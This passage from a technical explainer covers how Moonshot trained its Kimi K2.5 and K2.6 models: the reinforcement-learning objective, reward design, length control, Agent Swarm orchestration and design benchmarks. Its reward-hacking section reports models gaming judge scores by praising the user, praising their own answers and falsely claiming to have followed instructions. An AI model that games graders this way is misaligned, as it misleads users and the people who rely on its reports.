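(1/N) Σⱼ Σᵢ [ clip(ρⱼᵢ) × (rⱼ − r̄) − τ (log ρⱼᵢ)² ]

averaged over many problems. The terms work like this:

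- r̄ is the mean reward of the K answers, so rⱼ − r̄ is positive for a better-than-average answer and negative for a worse one. Many older methods train a second network to predict the expected reward. Here the other answers provide the comparison.
- ρⱼᵢ starts at about 1. Raising it increases the total if the answer was better than average, and lowering it does so if the answer was worse.
- The clip function removes the reward's influence on a token whose probability has changed too much. Moonshot defines the limits, α and β, on the logarithm of ρⱼᵢ.
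- The last term is a penalty for moving away from the old weights, and τ sets its strength. Doubling a token's probability costs as much as halving it.
- N is the total number of tokens generated in the batch.

*Kimi K2.5* describes training as minimizing this quantity, but with these signs training has to maximize it. The report doesn't give values for α, β or τ.

### An example with four answers

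Suppose K2.5 writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only answer A is correct. The mean reward is 0.25. If these answers were the whole batch, N would be 8,000:

| Answer | Tokens | Reward | Reward minus mean | Total weight in the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1 | +0.75 | +0.094 |
| B | 3,000 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.094 |
| C | 2,000 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.063 |
| D | 2,000 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.063 |

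The total weight is the number of tokens times the reward difference, divided by 8,000. Every token in A is reinforced equally, including any mistakes made before reaching the right result. Only training on many problems can separate the useful steps from the lucky ones.

Dividing by N makes every token count equally. If the formula divided each answer by its own length instead, each token in a long wrong answer would be penalized less than each token in a short one, and the model could learn to make its wrong answers longer.

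If all four answers had been right, or all four wrong, every difference from the mean would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the reward. For K2, Moonshot therefore tested the fine-tuned model on the mathematics, science and logic problems beforehand and kept only those of moderate difficulty.

Suppose the limits allow a token's probability to double or halve at most. If the probability of a token in answer A rises from 0.20 to 0.30, ρ is 1.5 and the reward continues to raise it. If it reaches 0.45, ρ is 2.25 and the reward no longer affects it.

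### Why K2.5 needs this kind of clipping

Moonshot generates answers with inference software built for speed and calculates weight updates with separate training software. Even with identical weights, the two programs round numbers differently and can assign different probabilities to the same token. A mixture of experts makes these mismatches worse, because a tiny difference in a router's scores can change which experts process the token.

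Some answers also come partly from older weights. If an agent's task takes too long, the system pauses it and resumes it in the next round of training, after the weights have changed.

Suppose the inference software gave a token in answer B a probability of 0.02, while the training software gives it 0.30. Then ρ is 15, although the model may have learned nothing in between. PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017, also clips this ratio, but only when an update would move a probability further in the direction it has already gone. B is a bad answer, so the update would reduce the token's probability and bring ρ back towards 1, and PPO doesn't clip it. Because the size of the update is proportional to ρ, it is 15 times as large as it would be if ρ were 1.

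K2.5's method ignores the reward for any token outside the limits, whether the answer was good or bad. This loses some useful corrections but prevents a few mismatched tokens from dominating an update. Moonshot found this clipping essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls, though it published no comparison with PPO or with an unclipped run.

K2's objective had no clipping. It minimized the square of

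rⱼ − r̄ − τ log(πⱼ / πⱼ,old)

where πⱼ and πⱼ,old are the new and old probabilities of the whole answer. Multiplying out the square gives a reward term and a squared penalty much like K2.5's. But the probability of a whole answer is the product of all its token probabilities, so small differences accumulate. If each token in a 20,000-token answer became just 0.1% more likely, the whole answer would become almost 500 million times more likely. Working with single tokens allows K2.5's training to discard the few that have drifted far and still learn from the rest.

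When training K2, Moonshot also mixed hand-picked examples into reinforcement learning so that the model wouldn't forget skills the tasks didn't cover. It made the model's answers more random at the start, to encourage new approaches, and less random later. The K2.5 report doesn't mention either method.

### Rewards for checkable tasks

When software can check the result, K2.5's reward follows a fixed rule, such as whether a mathematics answer matches the known solution. For K2's programming tasks, Moonshot took bug reports and proposed code changes from GitHub and built environments in which tests could check the model's fix.

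Most visual tasks give partial credit. When K2.5 marks points in an image, the software pairs them with the correct points, choosing the best overall match. Each pair earns less credit the further apart its points are. Missing and extra points also lower the score, so K2.5 can't earn full credit by marking the whole image.

Agent Swarm has additional rewards for creating sub-agents and for completing their tasks.

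### Generative reward models

No test can establish whether an explanation is helpful or a web page looks good. For such qualities, Moonshot uses generative reward models, which are language models that judge an output against written criteria. *Kimi K2.5* names these:

- helpfulness
- readiness of the response for use
- relevance to the context
- an appropriate level of detail
- the aesthetic quality of generated artifacts
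- strict adherence to instructions

The list follows "such as", so it may be incomplete. The judges give graded scores instead of a pass or fail, which lets training distinguish a good result from a slightly better one.

This system grew out of K2's, in which the model compared pairs of its own answers using several rubrics. Moonshot kept training K2's judging on results from checkable tasks, hoping the improvement would carry over to matters of taste. K2.5 extends the judging from conversation to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce artifacts such as documents or websites. Moonshot adds the judges' scores to the checkable rewards. For a website, tests could check that a form works while a judge rates the layout.

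### Reward hacking

A model trained on a judge's scores may learn to raise its scores without doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. Two rules in K2's rubrics suggest what form this took. One forbids opening an answer with praise for the user or the question, and the other forbids explaining why the answer is good. Either habit could raise the score without helping the user. K2's training also included a check for answers that falsely claimed to have followed an instruction.

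For K2.5, Moonshot used several alternative rubrics suited to different kinds of task, to keep the model from specializing in one. This should help against tricks that work on only one rubric, but it helps less if the judges share a weakness, such as a bias toward long answers or fashionable page designs. The report covers the problem in one sentence and gives no figures for how often reward hacking occurred, with one rubric or with several.

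K2's rules against reward hacking discouraged disclaimers such as "I might be wrong" and favoured a single clear answer. *Kimi K2* acknowledges that the model may therefore sound more certain than it should.

Independent tests suggest a related improvement in later models, which more often decline factual questions instead of answering them wrongly. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks language models, takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. The rate was 74% for K2 Thinking, about 65% for K2.5 and 39% for K2.6. Moonshot evidently changed something between K2.5 and K2.6 that lowered the rate, but the scores can't show whether the rubrics were responsible.

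### Toggle

Reinforcement learning tends to make reasoning longer, because extra steps and checks often help the model find the right answer, but they also add expense and time. For K2, Moonshot set a token limit for each type of task, then cut off and penalized answers that exceeded it.

The team later found that models trained under rigid limits had trouble using more tokens when they were allowed to. On hard problems they kept to short reasoning even when longer reasoning would have helped. K2.5's recipe addresses this with Toggle, which alternates between two phases, each lasting a fixed number of training rounds:

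- In the limited phase, a correct answer loses its reward if it is longer than the problem's token budget. This applies only when the mean reward for the problem has reached a threshold, λ, so the model doesn't have to be brief on problems it still usually gets wrong.
- In the unlimited phase, answers receive their normal reward at any length up to the model's maximum.

In symbols, the reward in the limited phase is

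r × 1 if r̄ < λ or length ≤ budget, and r × 0 otherwise

Each budget is a percentile of the lengths of the model's correct answers at the start of training, and it stays fixed after that. If Moonshot chose the 50th percentile, for example, the budget would be the median length. Moonshot hasn't published the percentile, the threshold or the length of the phases.

Suppose a problem has a budget of 6,000 tokens and λ is 0.5. The model gives three correct answers, of 4,000, 5,000 and 9,000 tokens, and one wrong answer. In the unlimited phase, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so all three correct answers are encouraged. In the limited phase, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.5, so the 9,000-token correct answer is discouraged as strongly as the wrong one.

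In Moonshot's tests on K2 Thinking, Toggle reduced output by 25% to 30% on average with little effect on accuracy, mostly by removing repeated checks and mechanical calculations. Training with Toggle on only mathematics and programming problems also shortened answers on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, which cover science and general knowledge. These results are good evidence that K2 Thinking wrote more than it needed to, but weaker evidence for the alternation itself, because Moonshot published no comparison with a model trained under a constant limit.

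### How many tokens the models use

Moonshot's own figures show a smaller reduction from K2 Thinking to K2.5 than in the Toggle experiment. These are average output tokens per question, in thousands:

| Test | K2 Thinking | K2.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 30 | 25 | 15 |
| HMMT, February 2025 (mathematics) | 35 | 27 | 16 |
| HMMT, November 2025 (mathematics) | 32 | 24 | 15 |
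| IMO-AnswerBench (mathematics) | 37 | 36 | 18 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 25 | 18 | 13 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 13 | 14 | 8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 29 | 24 | 13 |

On average across the seven tests, K2.5 used 16% fewer tokens than K2 Thinking, and it scored higher on all seven. K2.5 used about 70% more tokens than Gemini 3 Pro, which scored higher than K2.5 on six of the tests.

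K2.5 used fewer reasoning tokens than K2 Thinking, but K2.6 used more than either. In January 2026, Artificial Analysis counted about 95 million reasoning tokens for K2 Thinking across its Intelligence Index, a collection of tests, and about 82 million for K2.5. In April, it counted about 160 million for K2.6, nearly twice K2.5's total. GPT-5.4 used about 110 million and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 190 million, so K2.6's total was high but not unusual for a model of its ability. K3 later scored higher than K2.6 with 21% fewer output tokens, according to Artificial Analysis.

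Moonshot may still have used Toggle despite the increase, because budgets based on a model's own answers limit length only relative to where training started, and the phases without a limit reward longer reasoning whenever it works. But the 25% to 30% saving can't be assumed to apply to K2.6, which uses more tokens than either of the earlier models.

Guruprasad and colleagues found a far larger gap in their November 2026 maze study. The median output per query was 20,184 tokens for K2.6, 16,444 for Qwen 3.6-27B and 289 for Claude Opus 4.8. K2.6 thus wrote about 70 times as much as Claude to choose a single move. Running K2.6 cost $264.52, compared with $43.64 for Claude.

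Guruprasad and colleagues asked each model for one action per query and showed the current state only as an image, along with up to three earlier frames and a short written history. Each model could produce up to 64,000 tokens per query. K2.6 and Qwen ran with thinking mode on, while Claude used adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how much to reason about each move, at its "xhigh" setting. The 70-fold gap therefore reflects how well each model adjusts its effort to a small step, and it is weak evidence about token use on a hard mathematics problem.

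K2.6's extra reasoning didn't help much in the mazes. The model explored more of them than Claude but solved fewer. In a preliminary experiment on other mazes, turning on extended thinking raised the three models' combined successes only from 27 to 30 out of 45.

Long reasoning also makes users wait. Artificial Analysis found that K2.6 on Moonshot's API took 98 seconds to begin its visible answer with reasoning on, and 6 seconds with it off. The median for open-weight models of similar size was 16 seconds. Instant mode may be better for an agent that makes many simple decisions, provided the agent remains accurate.

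### Running 100,000 tasks at once

An agent's training task can take far longer than a mathematics problem, and much of that time is spent waiting for a program to finish or a web page to load. K2.5's training system can run up to 100,000 agent tasks at once, which keeps its GPUs busy generating tokens for some tasks while others wait. Moonshot hasn't said how many tasks it ran in total.

All the environments use the same basic interface, in which the model sends an action and receives an observation. Developers build a new environment by combining ready-made parts, including a set of tools, a judge that supplies the reward, and modules that vary the prompts. When a task starts, a manager program assigns it an environment with its own sandbox.

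The system passes tokens between its parts instead of converting them to text and back. The model might write "unable" as the tokens "un" and "able", but converting the text back could produce one token, "unable". Training would then adjust the probability of a token the model never chose. The system also records the probability that the inference software gave each token so it can correct for the mismatch with the training software.

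Some existing agent programs can communicate with a model only through a standard API, which doesn't carry the detail that training requires. For these, Moonshot built a gateway between the program and the model that records every request and response in that detail. Moonshot can therefore train K2.5 in these programs without modifying them.

A task can also start other tasks and wait for their results. This lets one agent judge another's work, and the system uses it to run the sub-agents in Agent Swarm's training.

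## Agent Swarm: training one model to direct many

Agent Swarm is Moonshot's system for splitting a task among many agents that work in parallel. One instance of the model, the orchestrator, reads the request, creates sub-agents, gives each of them part of the job and combines their results. Moonshot introduced the system with K2.5 and expanded it for K2.6.

A sub-agent is a complete instance of the model, including its experts, with its own instructions, tools and context window. Sub-agents are unrelated to the experts themselves, which process single tokens and can't carry out a task. Many sub-agents can share one copy of the weights on a server, but each needs its own key-value cache.

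Agent Swarm also differs from a scripted multi-agent system, in which a programmer fixes the roles and their order in advance. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* traces the idea to an employee who was writing a Python script to make Kimi collect stock news. At line 100 she realized she was coding a multi-agent system by hand, and wondered why the model couldn't design one itself. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines a swarm as a system in which a single orchestrator creates sub-agents during the run to suit the task, and the sub-agents work in parallel.

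### A run with two tools

K2.5's orchestrator can search the web, browse and run code like any other agent. *Kimi K2.5* lists two further tools:

- `create_subagent` takes a name and a system prompt, and stores them as a reusable role.
- `assign_task` takes the name of a role and a description of a task. It starts an agent in that role, which returns a single message when it finishes. The orchestrator can make many of these calls at once.

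In the *Black Myth: Wukong* example, the orchestrator first created 32 sub-agents and gave each one the path of a different video and the name of a file for its analysis. Each sub-agent also returned a short summary. The orchestrator then read the saved files, chose the best moments and created nine more sub-agents to cut video clips. Finally, it built a web page from the clips and the timeline.

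The orchestrator split the work partly because its reasoning cites an instruction file with directions to use parallel sub-agents for videos of 25 MB or more. The run is therefore stronger evidence that K2.5 can coordinate sub-agents than that it can determine when to create them.

Only the returned messages enter the orchestrator's context, so the 32 sub-agents could together use up to 8.4 million tokens without filling the orchestrator's window. The messages still have to fit in that window, and 300 sub-agents returning 500 tokens each would take up 57% of it.

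The orchestrator also can't detect what a sub-agent leaves out of its report unless it checks the work. In K2.5's version, sub-agents couldn't communicate directly with each other, although Moonshot planned to add this. The system therefore suits jobs with independent parts, such as researching 100 companies, better than jobs whose parts depend on each other.

### Training only the orchestrator

Moonshot calls its training method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning (PARL). It uses the same objective as K2.5's other reinforcement learning, but updates only the orchestrator. The sub-agents run on a fixed earlier checkpoint, and PARL treats their reports as information from outside the model, like search results.

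Moonshot gives two reasons for freezing the sub-agents. The first is that it's hard to tell which agent is responsible for a result. Suppose ten sub-agents each look up one company, and one error spoils the final table. If the low reward applied to all of them, training would discourage the nine good searches along with the bad one. With the sub-agents frozen, training adjusts only the orchestrator's choices, such as how to divide the work and whether to check the results.

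The second reason is stability. If the sub-agents also changed during training, instructions from the orchestrator that worked at one stage might fail at the next.

Freezing the sub-agents doesn't completely solve the credit problem, because an orchestrator makes many decisions in a run that all share one final reward. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) points out that ordinary training runs don't show what would have happened if the orchestrator hadn't created a sub-agent at a given moment. Freezing also means that PARL can't teach sub-agents to write more useful reports, so they have to learn that in other training.

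To save computation, Moonshot began with small sub-agent models and switched to larger ones later. The training tasks included broad searches across many sources, searches with several lines of reasoning, analysis of long documents and large batches of downloads. Moonshot made the tasks too big for one agent to finish easily within the step limit, rather than telling the model in the prompts to work in parallel.

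Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm [Beta]*, a help page, also names PARL as the training method for K2.6's larger swarm but adds no details beyond those published for K2.5. Moonshot probably reused the method, but whether it trained the orchestrator further for K2.6 is unknown.

### The three-part reward

The reward for a run is

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf

The last term, r_perf, scores the final result. The other two help the orchestrator learn to delegate.

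The term r_parallel rewards creating sub-agents. Without it, training can end in what Moonshot calls "serial collapse", where the orchestrator does everything itself. Collapse is a risk because the model can already work alone, while its first attempts at delegating are likely to be clumsy. If those attempts score worse than working alone, training discourages delegation before the model gets good at it.

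But rewarding the orchestrator for creating sub-agents can lead to the opposite failure, "spurious parallelism", in which it creates many sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly. The term r_finish counters this by rewarding the share of subtasks that the sub-agents complete.

Both weights, λ₁ and λ₂, decrease to zero during training, so eventually the reward depends only on the result. If they stayed positive, the orchestrator would still be rewarded for creating sub-agents, even for a question it could answer in one step.

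The extra terms also help with very hard tasks. When every attempt fails, r_perf provides no learning signal, but the extra terms still give an attempt that delegated successfully a higher score than one that didn't delegate.

The finish rate is an imperfect safeguard because a sub-agent can easily complete a pointless subtask. Moonshot hasn't said how it judges completion, and it hasn't published the weights of the extra terms or a training run without them. It reports that accuracy and the average amount of parallel work both rose during training.

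### Critical steps

Moonshot limits the length of a run in "critical steps", which approximate how long the user has to wait. A run consists of stages. In each stage, the orchestrator acts, usually in one step, and may start a group of sub-agents. The stage lasts until the slowest of them finishes:

critical steps = Σₜ ( S_main,t + maxᵢ S_sub,i,t )

Here S_main,t is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, and S_sub,i,t is the number that sub-agent i takes.

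Suppose a job needs 105 steps of work. The orchestrator uses one step to hand it to three sub-agents, which take 20, 25 and 60 steps. The stage costs 1 + 60 = 61 critical steps, and the first two sub-agents are idle for more than half of that time. An even split is much faster:

| | Steps of work | Critical steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 105 | 105 |
| Sub-agents taking 20, 25 and 60 steps | 105 | 61 |
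| Sub-agents taking 35 steps each | 105 | 36 |

Adding a fourth sub-agent to the uneven split would help only if it took over some of the 60-step share. The orchestrator therefore has a reason to balance the work rather than just create more sub-agents.

The measure counts every step equally, although one may fetch a short page and another may involve thousands of tokens of reasoning. It also doesn't account for total work. A hundred sub-agents taking 35 steps each count as 36 critical steps, the same as three would, though they use over 30 times as much computation. The limit therefore pushes the model towards fast runs, which may still use a lot of computation.

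### How much the swarm improves results

Moonshot tested K2.5's swarm on BrowseComp, WideSearch and an unpublished in-house benchmark. K2.6 has a swarm score only for BrowseComp:

| Test | One agent | One agent with context management | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, K2.5 | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| BrowseComp, K2.6 | – | 83.2 | 86.3 |
| WideSearch, K2.5 | 72.7 | – | 79.0 |
| WideSearch, K2.6 | – | 80.8 | – |
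| In-house Swarm Bench, K2.5 | 41.6 | – | 58.3 |

*Kimi K2.5* emphasizes the swarm's 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp, from 60.6 to 78.4. But context management alone raised the single agent's score to 74.9, an increase equal to 80% of that gain. The swarm's advantage over a single agent with context management is 3.5 points for K2.5 and 3.1 for K2.6.

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, so a 3.5-point difference is about 44 questions. Moonshot ran K2.5 on the test only once, and chance could explain part of a difference that small. Still, the two models show nearly the same gain, so the modest advantage is probably real. Some of it may come from the swarm doing more work, since the orchestrator could take 15 steps and each sub-agent up to 100. Moonshot doesn't report how many tokens the swarm used.

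The WideSearch gain of 6.3 points has a similar weakness, because K2.5's single agent had no context management on that test. K2.6's single agent did have context management, and it scored higher than K2.5's swarm.

The in-house test shows a gain of 16.7 points. It covers open-ended web research, batch downloads, reading more than 100 documents and writing texts of over 100,000 words. Moonshot built the swarm for these jobs, so the result shows what it can add under favourable conditions.

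Speed is the stronger argument for the swarm. On WideSearch, it reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and the advantage grew with the target score. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time increased from about 1.8 to over 7 times a reference value, while the swarm's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6 times that value.

It isn't clear whether Moonshot measured the 3 to 4.5 times speedup in elapsed time. The technical report describes it as execution time, but the K2.5 launch post describes it as a reduction in critical steps that translates into "up to" 4.5 times less waiting. The actual time saved depends on whether the servers can run all the sub-agents at full speed.

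Moonshot's help pages list a BrowseComp increase from 15.9% to 33.3%, which doesn't match the technical report's scores. Without an explanation of how Moonshot obtained this result, it is best ignored.

### What 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps mean

According to Moonshot AI, K2.6's swarm can grow to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 coordinated steps, up from 100 and 1,500 for K2.5. Moonshot's help page gives "over 4,000 tool calls per task", so the 4,000 steps are a total for the whole swarm, not for each sub-agent as The Decoder reported.

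At full size, the swarm averages about 13 steps per sub-agent, slightly fewer than K2.5's 15. That is enough to run a few searches, open several pages and write a summary, but not to investigate a difficult question. In K2.5's BrowseComp test, each sub-agent could take up to 100 steps. If each used all 100, 4,000 steps would be enough for only 40 sub-agents. The larger swarm therefore mainly suits bigger collections of small jobs.

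The announcement includes no test with 300 sub-agents and doesn't specify how many sub-agents produced the BrowseComp score of 86.3. In its largest example, K2.6 created 100 sub-agents to match a CV to 100 jobs in California and write a customized résumé for each.

Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm Capabilities*, a later help page, describes a run with 300 sub-agents to find the top three creators in each of 100 YouTube niches. However, the picture's caption says there were 100 sub-agents, as does Moonshot's earlier account of the same example with K2.5. Moonshot may have updated the text to match the new limit.

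Moonshot hasn't explained what made the increase possible. Better training, more servers or a higher software limit could each allow an orchestrator to manage more sub-agents. Zhang treats K2.6's numbers as a company's description of its product and draws no conclusions from them about training. Among the 84 works in Zhang's survey, K2.5 is the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator, but Moonshot has disclosed too little about the data and settings for anyone to reproduce it.

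### An outside test of K2.5 as an orchestrator

Gao and colleagues tested ten models as orchestrators, including K2.5 but not K2.6, on eight kinds of task with 50 examples each. All the orchestrators used the same harness and chose sub-agents from the same pool of smaller models. They couldn't use tools or answer by themselves, so the scores depended on how well they delegated and combined the results.

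K2.5 came ninth, with an average of 32.8. GPT-5.4 led with 50.5, and three other open-weight models scored about 40. K2.5 did well at finding the causes of software failures and in a treasure-hunt game, where it came second, but the best scores on those tasks were only about 10. On batch downloads, which were part of its swarm training, it scored 36.5 against GPT-5.4's 87.8. On wide search, another focus of that training, it scored 12.1 against 38.7.

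K2.5 ran more sub-agents at once than any other model, but it didn't save the most time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer and saved at least as much, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most with a moderate number. This looks like the pointless delegation that PARL was meant to prevent. The training may have made K2.5 prone to creating too many sub-agents, although one of the Qwen models was similar.

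The test put K2.5 at a disadvantage because Moonshot had trained it to direct models from its own family in Moonshot's software, with the option of doing some of the work itself. Its score of 12.1 therefore can't be compared with the 79.0 that Moonshot reports for WideSearch. But the results suggest that K2.5's skill as an orchestrator depends heavily on the setup it was trained in, which matters to anyone planning to use the downloaded weights elsewhere.

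### Running a swarm, and what it costs

The published weights don't include the software that starts the sub-agents, keeps their contexts separate and collects their results. *The swarm that designs itself* (Bhabra, 2026) describes an open replacement from Doubleword, a company that sells access to models. The replacement gives K2.6 the same two tools and adds a stage in which separate agents try to refute each finding.

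Doubleword used it to look for security flaws in a program with 512 source files, about 2.4 million tokens of code. The run took 348 model calls and 5.6 million tokens, and cost about $6.70. The checking stage rejected roughly half of the suspected flaws.

Bhabra estimates that a single agent would have used about 300 million tokens and cost about $300. That estimate is projected from a run that covered only 7% of the code and used Claude Opus, a more expensive model. There is also no comparison of how many real flaws each approach found, so the 45-fold difference in cost is weak evidence of a swarm's value.

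However, a swarm can use fewer tokens because each sub-agent's history stays short. An agent's harness sends the whole history back to the model at every step. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, a single agent processes about 10 million input tokens over 100 steps, while ten sub-agents taking 10 steps each process only about 1.1 million in total. The saving in money is smaller, since providers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. For K2.6, Moonshot charged $0.16 per million such tokens instead of $0.95, according to *Kimi K2.6 Challenges Open-Weights Champs*.

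This advantage disappears if the sub-agents repeat one another's work or if the user gives the swarm a much larger job. In practice, a typical swarm run used about three times as many credits as an ordinary agent task. The $39 monthly plan in Moonshot AI's *Pricing details* for June 2026 covered about 150 agent tasks or 50 swarm runs, which works out to roughly 80 cents per swarm run. The $99 and $199 plans had the same ratio of agent tasks to swarm runs.

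The same plans allowed four or eight "concurrent subtasks". Moonshot doesn't explain the term, but if it means sub-agents running at once, subscribers could run far fewer than 300. Moonshot has since moved its Agent Swarm service to K3.

### Claw Groups

Moonshot released Claw Groups as a research preview alongside K2.6. Whereas Agent Swarm's orchestrator creates all the sub-agents, Claw Groups lets users bring existing agents, which can run on different devices, use models from other companies and keep their own tools and memories. People can also take part. K2.6 coordinates the group, assigning tasks according to each agent's skills and reassigning them if an agent fails or stalls.

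Moonshot AI says it uses Claw Groups for its own marketing, with separate agents for demos, benchmarks, social media and videos, but has published no test results for the feature. The closest evidence is K2.5's weak performance with other companies' models in SwarmBench. Better information about the available agents might help. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 notes from earlier runs, including profiles of how well each sub-agent model had done on different tasks, and its scores rose on all four tasks they tested. Removing the profiles lowered its scores more than removing any other kind of note.

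## Coding-driven interface design

In coding-driven design, K2.6 produces a visual interface by writing the code that displays it. According to Moonshot AI's model card, it can work from a written prompt or from visual input, such as a screenshot. Either way, its output is text in languages that a browser can turn into a page:

- HTML contains the page's content and structure, such as headings and buttons, and works with CSS, which sets colours, sizes and positions.
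- React is a JavaScript library for building pages from reusable parts that change as the user acts.
- SVG describes drawings as shapes with coordinates, so a logo stays sharp at any size.

This line of HTML, for example, produces a green button with rounded corners:

`<button style="background:#1f6f5c; color:white; border-radius:8px">Book a workshop</button>`

When a button is written in code, a developer can change its label by typing a new one, attach an action and let it resize for a phone. An image generator could produce a picture of the same button, but clicking it would do nothing, and changing the words would mean generating the picture again.

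Coding-driven design is different from reproducing a mock-up exactly. If a mock-up has a 24-pixel gap between two panels and K2.6 makes it 32 pixels, the page may look just as good, but it is an inaccurate copy. Moonshot AI mostly claims that K2.6 makes attractive pages that work. Its product page shows K2.6 turning a dashboard design into React code, but it gives no measure of how closely the result matched the design.

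### What Moonshot claims

In its announcement, Moonshot AI says K2.6 can turn a simple prompt into a complete front end, the part of a website that runs in the browser. The company emphasizes "hero sections" (the large opening areas of pages), interactive elements and animations that start as the visitor scrolls. K2.6 can also call image and video generators to make matching pictures and clips for the page.

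Moonshot also claims some "full-stack" ability, meaning K2.6 can write the server and database code behind the page. Moonshot is more cautious here, describing simple workflows with a login and a database for light uses such as recording transactions.

The SGLang cookbook's page on Kimi K2.6 lists the animation tools. The GSAP and Framer Motion libraries move and fade parts of a page, Three.js draws 3D scenes, and WebGL gives a page access to the computer's graphics chip.

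On its product page, Moonshot promises "Awwwards-level" interfaces, a reference to a site that gives awards for web design, but cites no verdict from the site's judges. Moonshot also describes an example in which K2.6 found 30 shops in Los Angeles that had no website and built a "high-converting" landing page for each, but it gives no visitor numbers. A page's conversion rate is the share of visitors who buy something or sign up, so it can't be known until people have visited the page.

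### From a request to a finished page

Moonshot says K2.6 Agent made the examples in the announcement from a single prompt "with preconfigured harnesses and tools". The announcement doesn't describe that setup, but such systems usually divide the work similarly.

Suppose a silversmith asks for a landing page with a form for booking workshops and, at the top, a "liquid-metal hero with soft caustics". That phrase is a sample prompt from BestHub's *Kimi K2.6 Launch*, an article on a developer site. (Caustics are the bright, wavering patterns that light makes on the bottom of a pool.)

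| Stage | What K2.6 writes | What other software does |
|---|---|---|
| Setup | Nothing yet | The harness adds standing instructions, a list of tools and perhaps a starter project |
| Planning | The page's sections, colours and fonts | – |
| Pictures | A description of each picture | An image generator makes the pictures, and the harness saves them |
| Page | HTML or React code, styles and animations | The harness saves the code and installs any libraries it needs |
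| Bookings | The form, the layout of the database and the code that connects them | A server runs the code, and the database stores the bookings |
| Display | – | A browser turns the code into a visible page |
| Checking | Corrections | The harness returns error messages and perhaps a screenshot |

For the liquid metal effect, K2.6 writes a shader, a short program that calculates the colour of one pixel from its position and the time. The graphics chip runs it for every pixel in every frame. Filling a window of 1440 × 900 pixels at 60 frames per second takes about 78 million runs per second. The model isn't involved in running the shader, so the animation uses no further tokens, though it may drain a visitor's phone battery.

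Scroll effects need less code. K2.6 writes a few lines of JavaScript to detect when a section comes into view and a CSS rule to slide it into place.

If the harness returns a screenshot, K2.6 can check it for overlapping text or a missing picture. A 1440 × 900 screenshot takes up 1,716 tokens, few enough for the model to check several versions. To check whether an animation stutters, the model would need a video or a series of screenshots, and the announcement doesn't say whether Moonshot's harness sends either.

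Much of the result may therefore come from the setup. A starter project with good fonts and spacing would improve any model's pages, and with a ready-made login service, K2.6 would need to write only a few lines of code to add logins. Moonshot describes one group of its examples as having "built-in database and authentication", which could refer to the websites or to the platform they run on. The downloadable weights don't include the image generator or the database, so the same prompt may produce plainer pages for people who run the model themselves.

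### Training that may support the skill

Three parts of K2.5's training, described in *Kimi K2.5*, probably contributed to K2.6's design skill if K2.6 inherited them.

The most directly relevant training data is a large collection of code in HTML, React, SVG and other formats, paired with screenshots of what it produces. Such pairs are easy to make because software can render existing code and capture the result, so the screenshot always matches the code. If the screenshot comes first in the training sequence, the model has to predict the code from it, which is the same task a user sets by uploading a screenshot and asking for the code. Moonshot said it aimed to connect the structure of code with the layout it produces. That connection could also help when the prompt is only text, since the model has to anticipate how the page will look.

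Most of the joint pre-training used short sequences, which limited what the model could learn from these pairs. A full-HD screenshot leaves only about 1,400 tokens for code, enough for a section of a page but often not for a whole animated page. Moonshot may have used smaller screenshots or saved complete pages for the later long-context stage.

K2.5's training data includes screenshots paired with records of user actions, some of which are human-annotated demonstrations. This data mainly teaches a model to operate interfaces, but it may also help with design, because a model that has learned what happens after someone presses "Add to cart" can better infer what the button's code should do. It should also help an agent test its own page by clicking through it.

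K2.5's generative reward models scored aesthetic quality, but the report doesn't specify whether they evaluated the rendered page or only its code. This matters because tidy code can still produce a page where a heading covers a photograph.

No published experiment isolates the effect of the paired data, the action records or the aesthetic reward. To measure each effect, Moonshot would have to train an otherwise identical model without that component and compare the pages the two models produce. *Kimi K2.5* claims state-of-the-art results in turning images and videos into code, but it bases this claim on internal evaluations, and none of the benchmarks in its main results table tests this skill.

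### Kimi Design Bench

Moonshot's own evidence for K2.6's design skill comes from Kimi Design Bench, an internal test with four categories:

- tasks with visual input
- landing pages
- full-stack applications
- general creative programming

Moonshot AI compared K2.6 with Google AI Studio, where users can build apps with Google's Gemini models. Its announcement shows the results in a chart and calls them "promising", but the text doesn't discuss any figures. BestHub's *How Kimi K2.6 Redefines AI Agents* reports that K2.6 outperformed Google AI Studio running a Gemini 3 model.

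The description of the test omits nearly all the details needed to interpret a lead. It doesn't give the number of tasks, the prompts or the number of pages each system made per prompt. It also doesn't specify whether people or a language model judged the pages, or whether the judges knew which system had made each page.

If K2.6 won 60% of 50 comparisons, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points either way, so the two systems could easily be equally good. With 1,000 comparisons, the margin would be about 3 points and the lead would be convincing.

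Moonshot trained K2.5, and perhaps K2.6, to score well with a judge model that rated appearance by Moonshot's own criteria. If a similar model graded Kimi Design Bench, K2.6 would have an advantage that might not carry over to human visitors.

Google AI Studio also has its own instructions and tools, so K2.6 could win because of Moonshot's templates or image generator.

*UI-Bench* (Jung, Garcinuno and Mateega, 2025) describes a better-documented test and shows what Moonshot could have published. It gave 30 prompts to ten tools that build apps and websites from text. Experts compared the resulting 300 sites in pairs and made more than 4,000 judgments, so each site appeared in an average of about 27 comparisons. The paper reports confidence intervals for its rankings. UI-Bench predates K2.6 by eight months, so it provides no evidence about the model.

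### How people rank K2.6's websites

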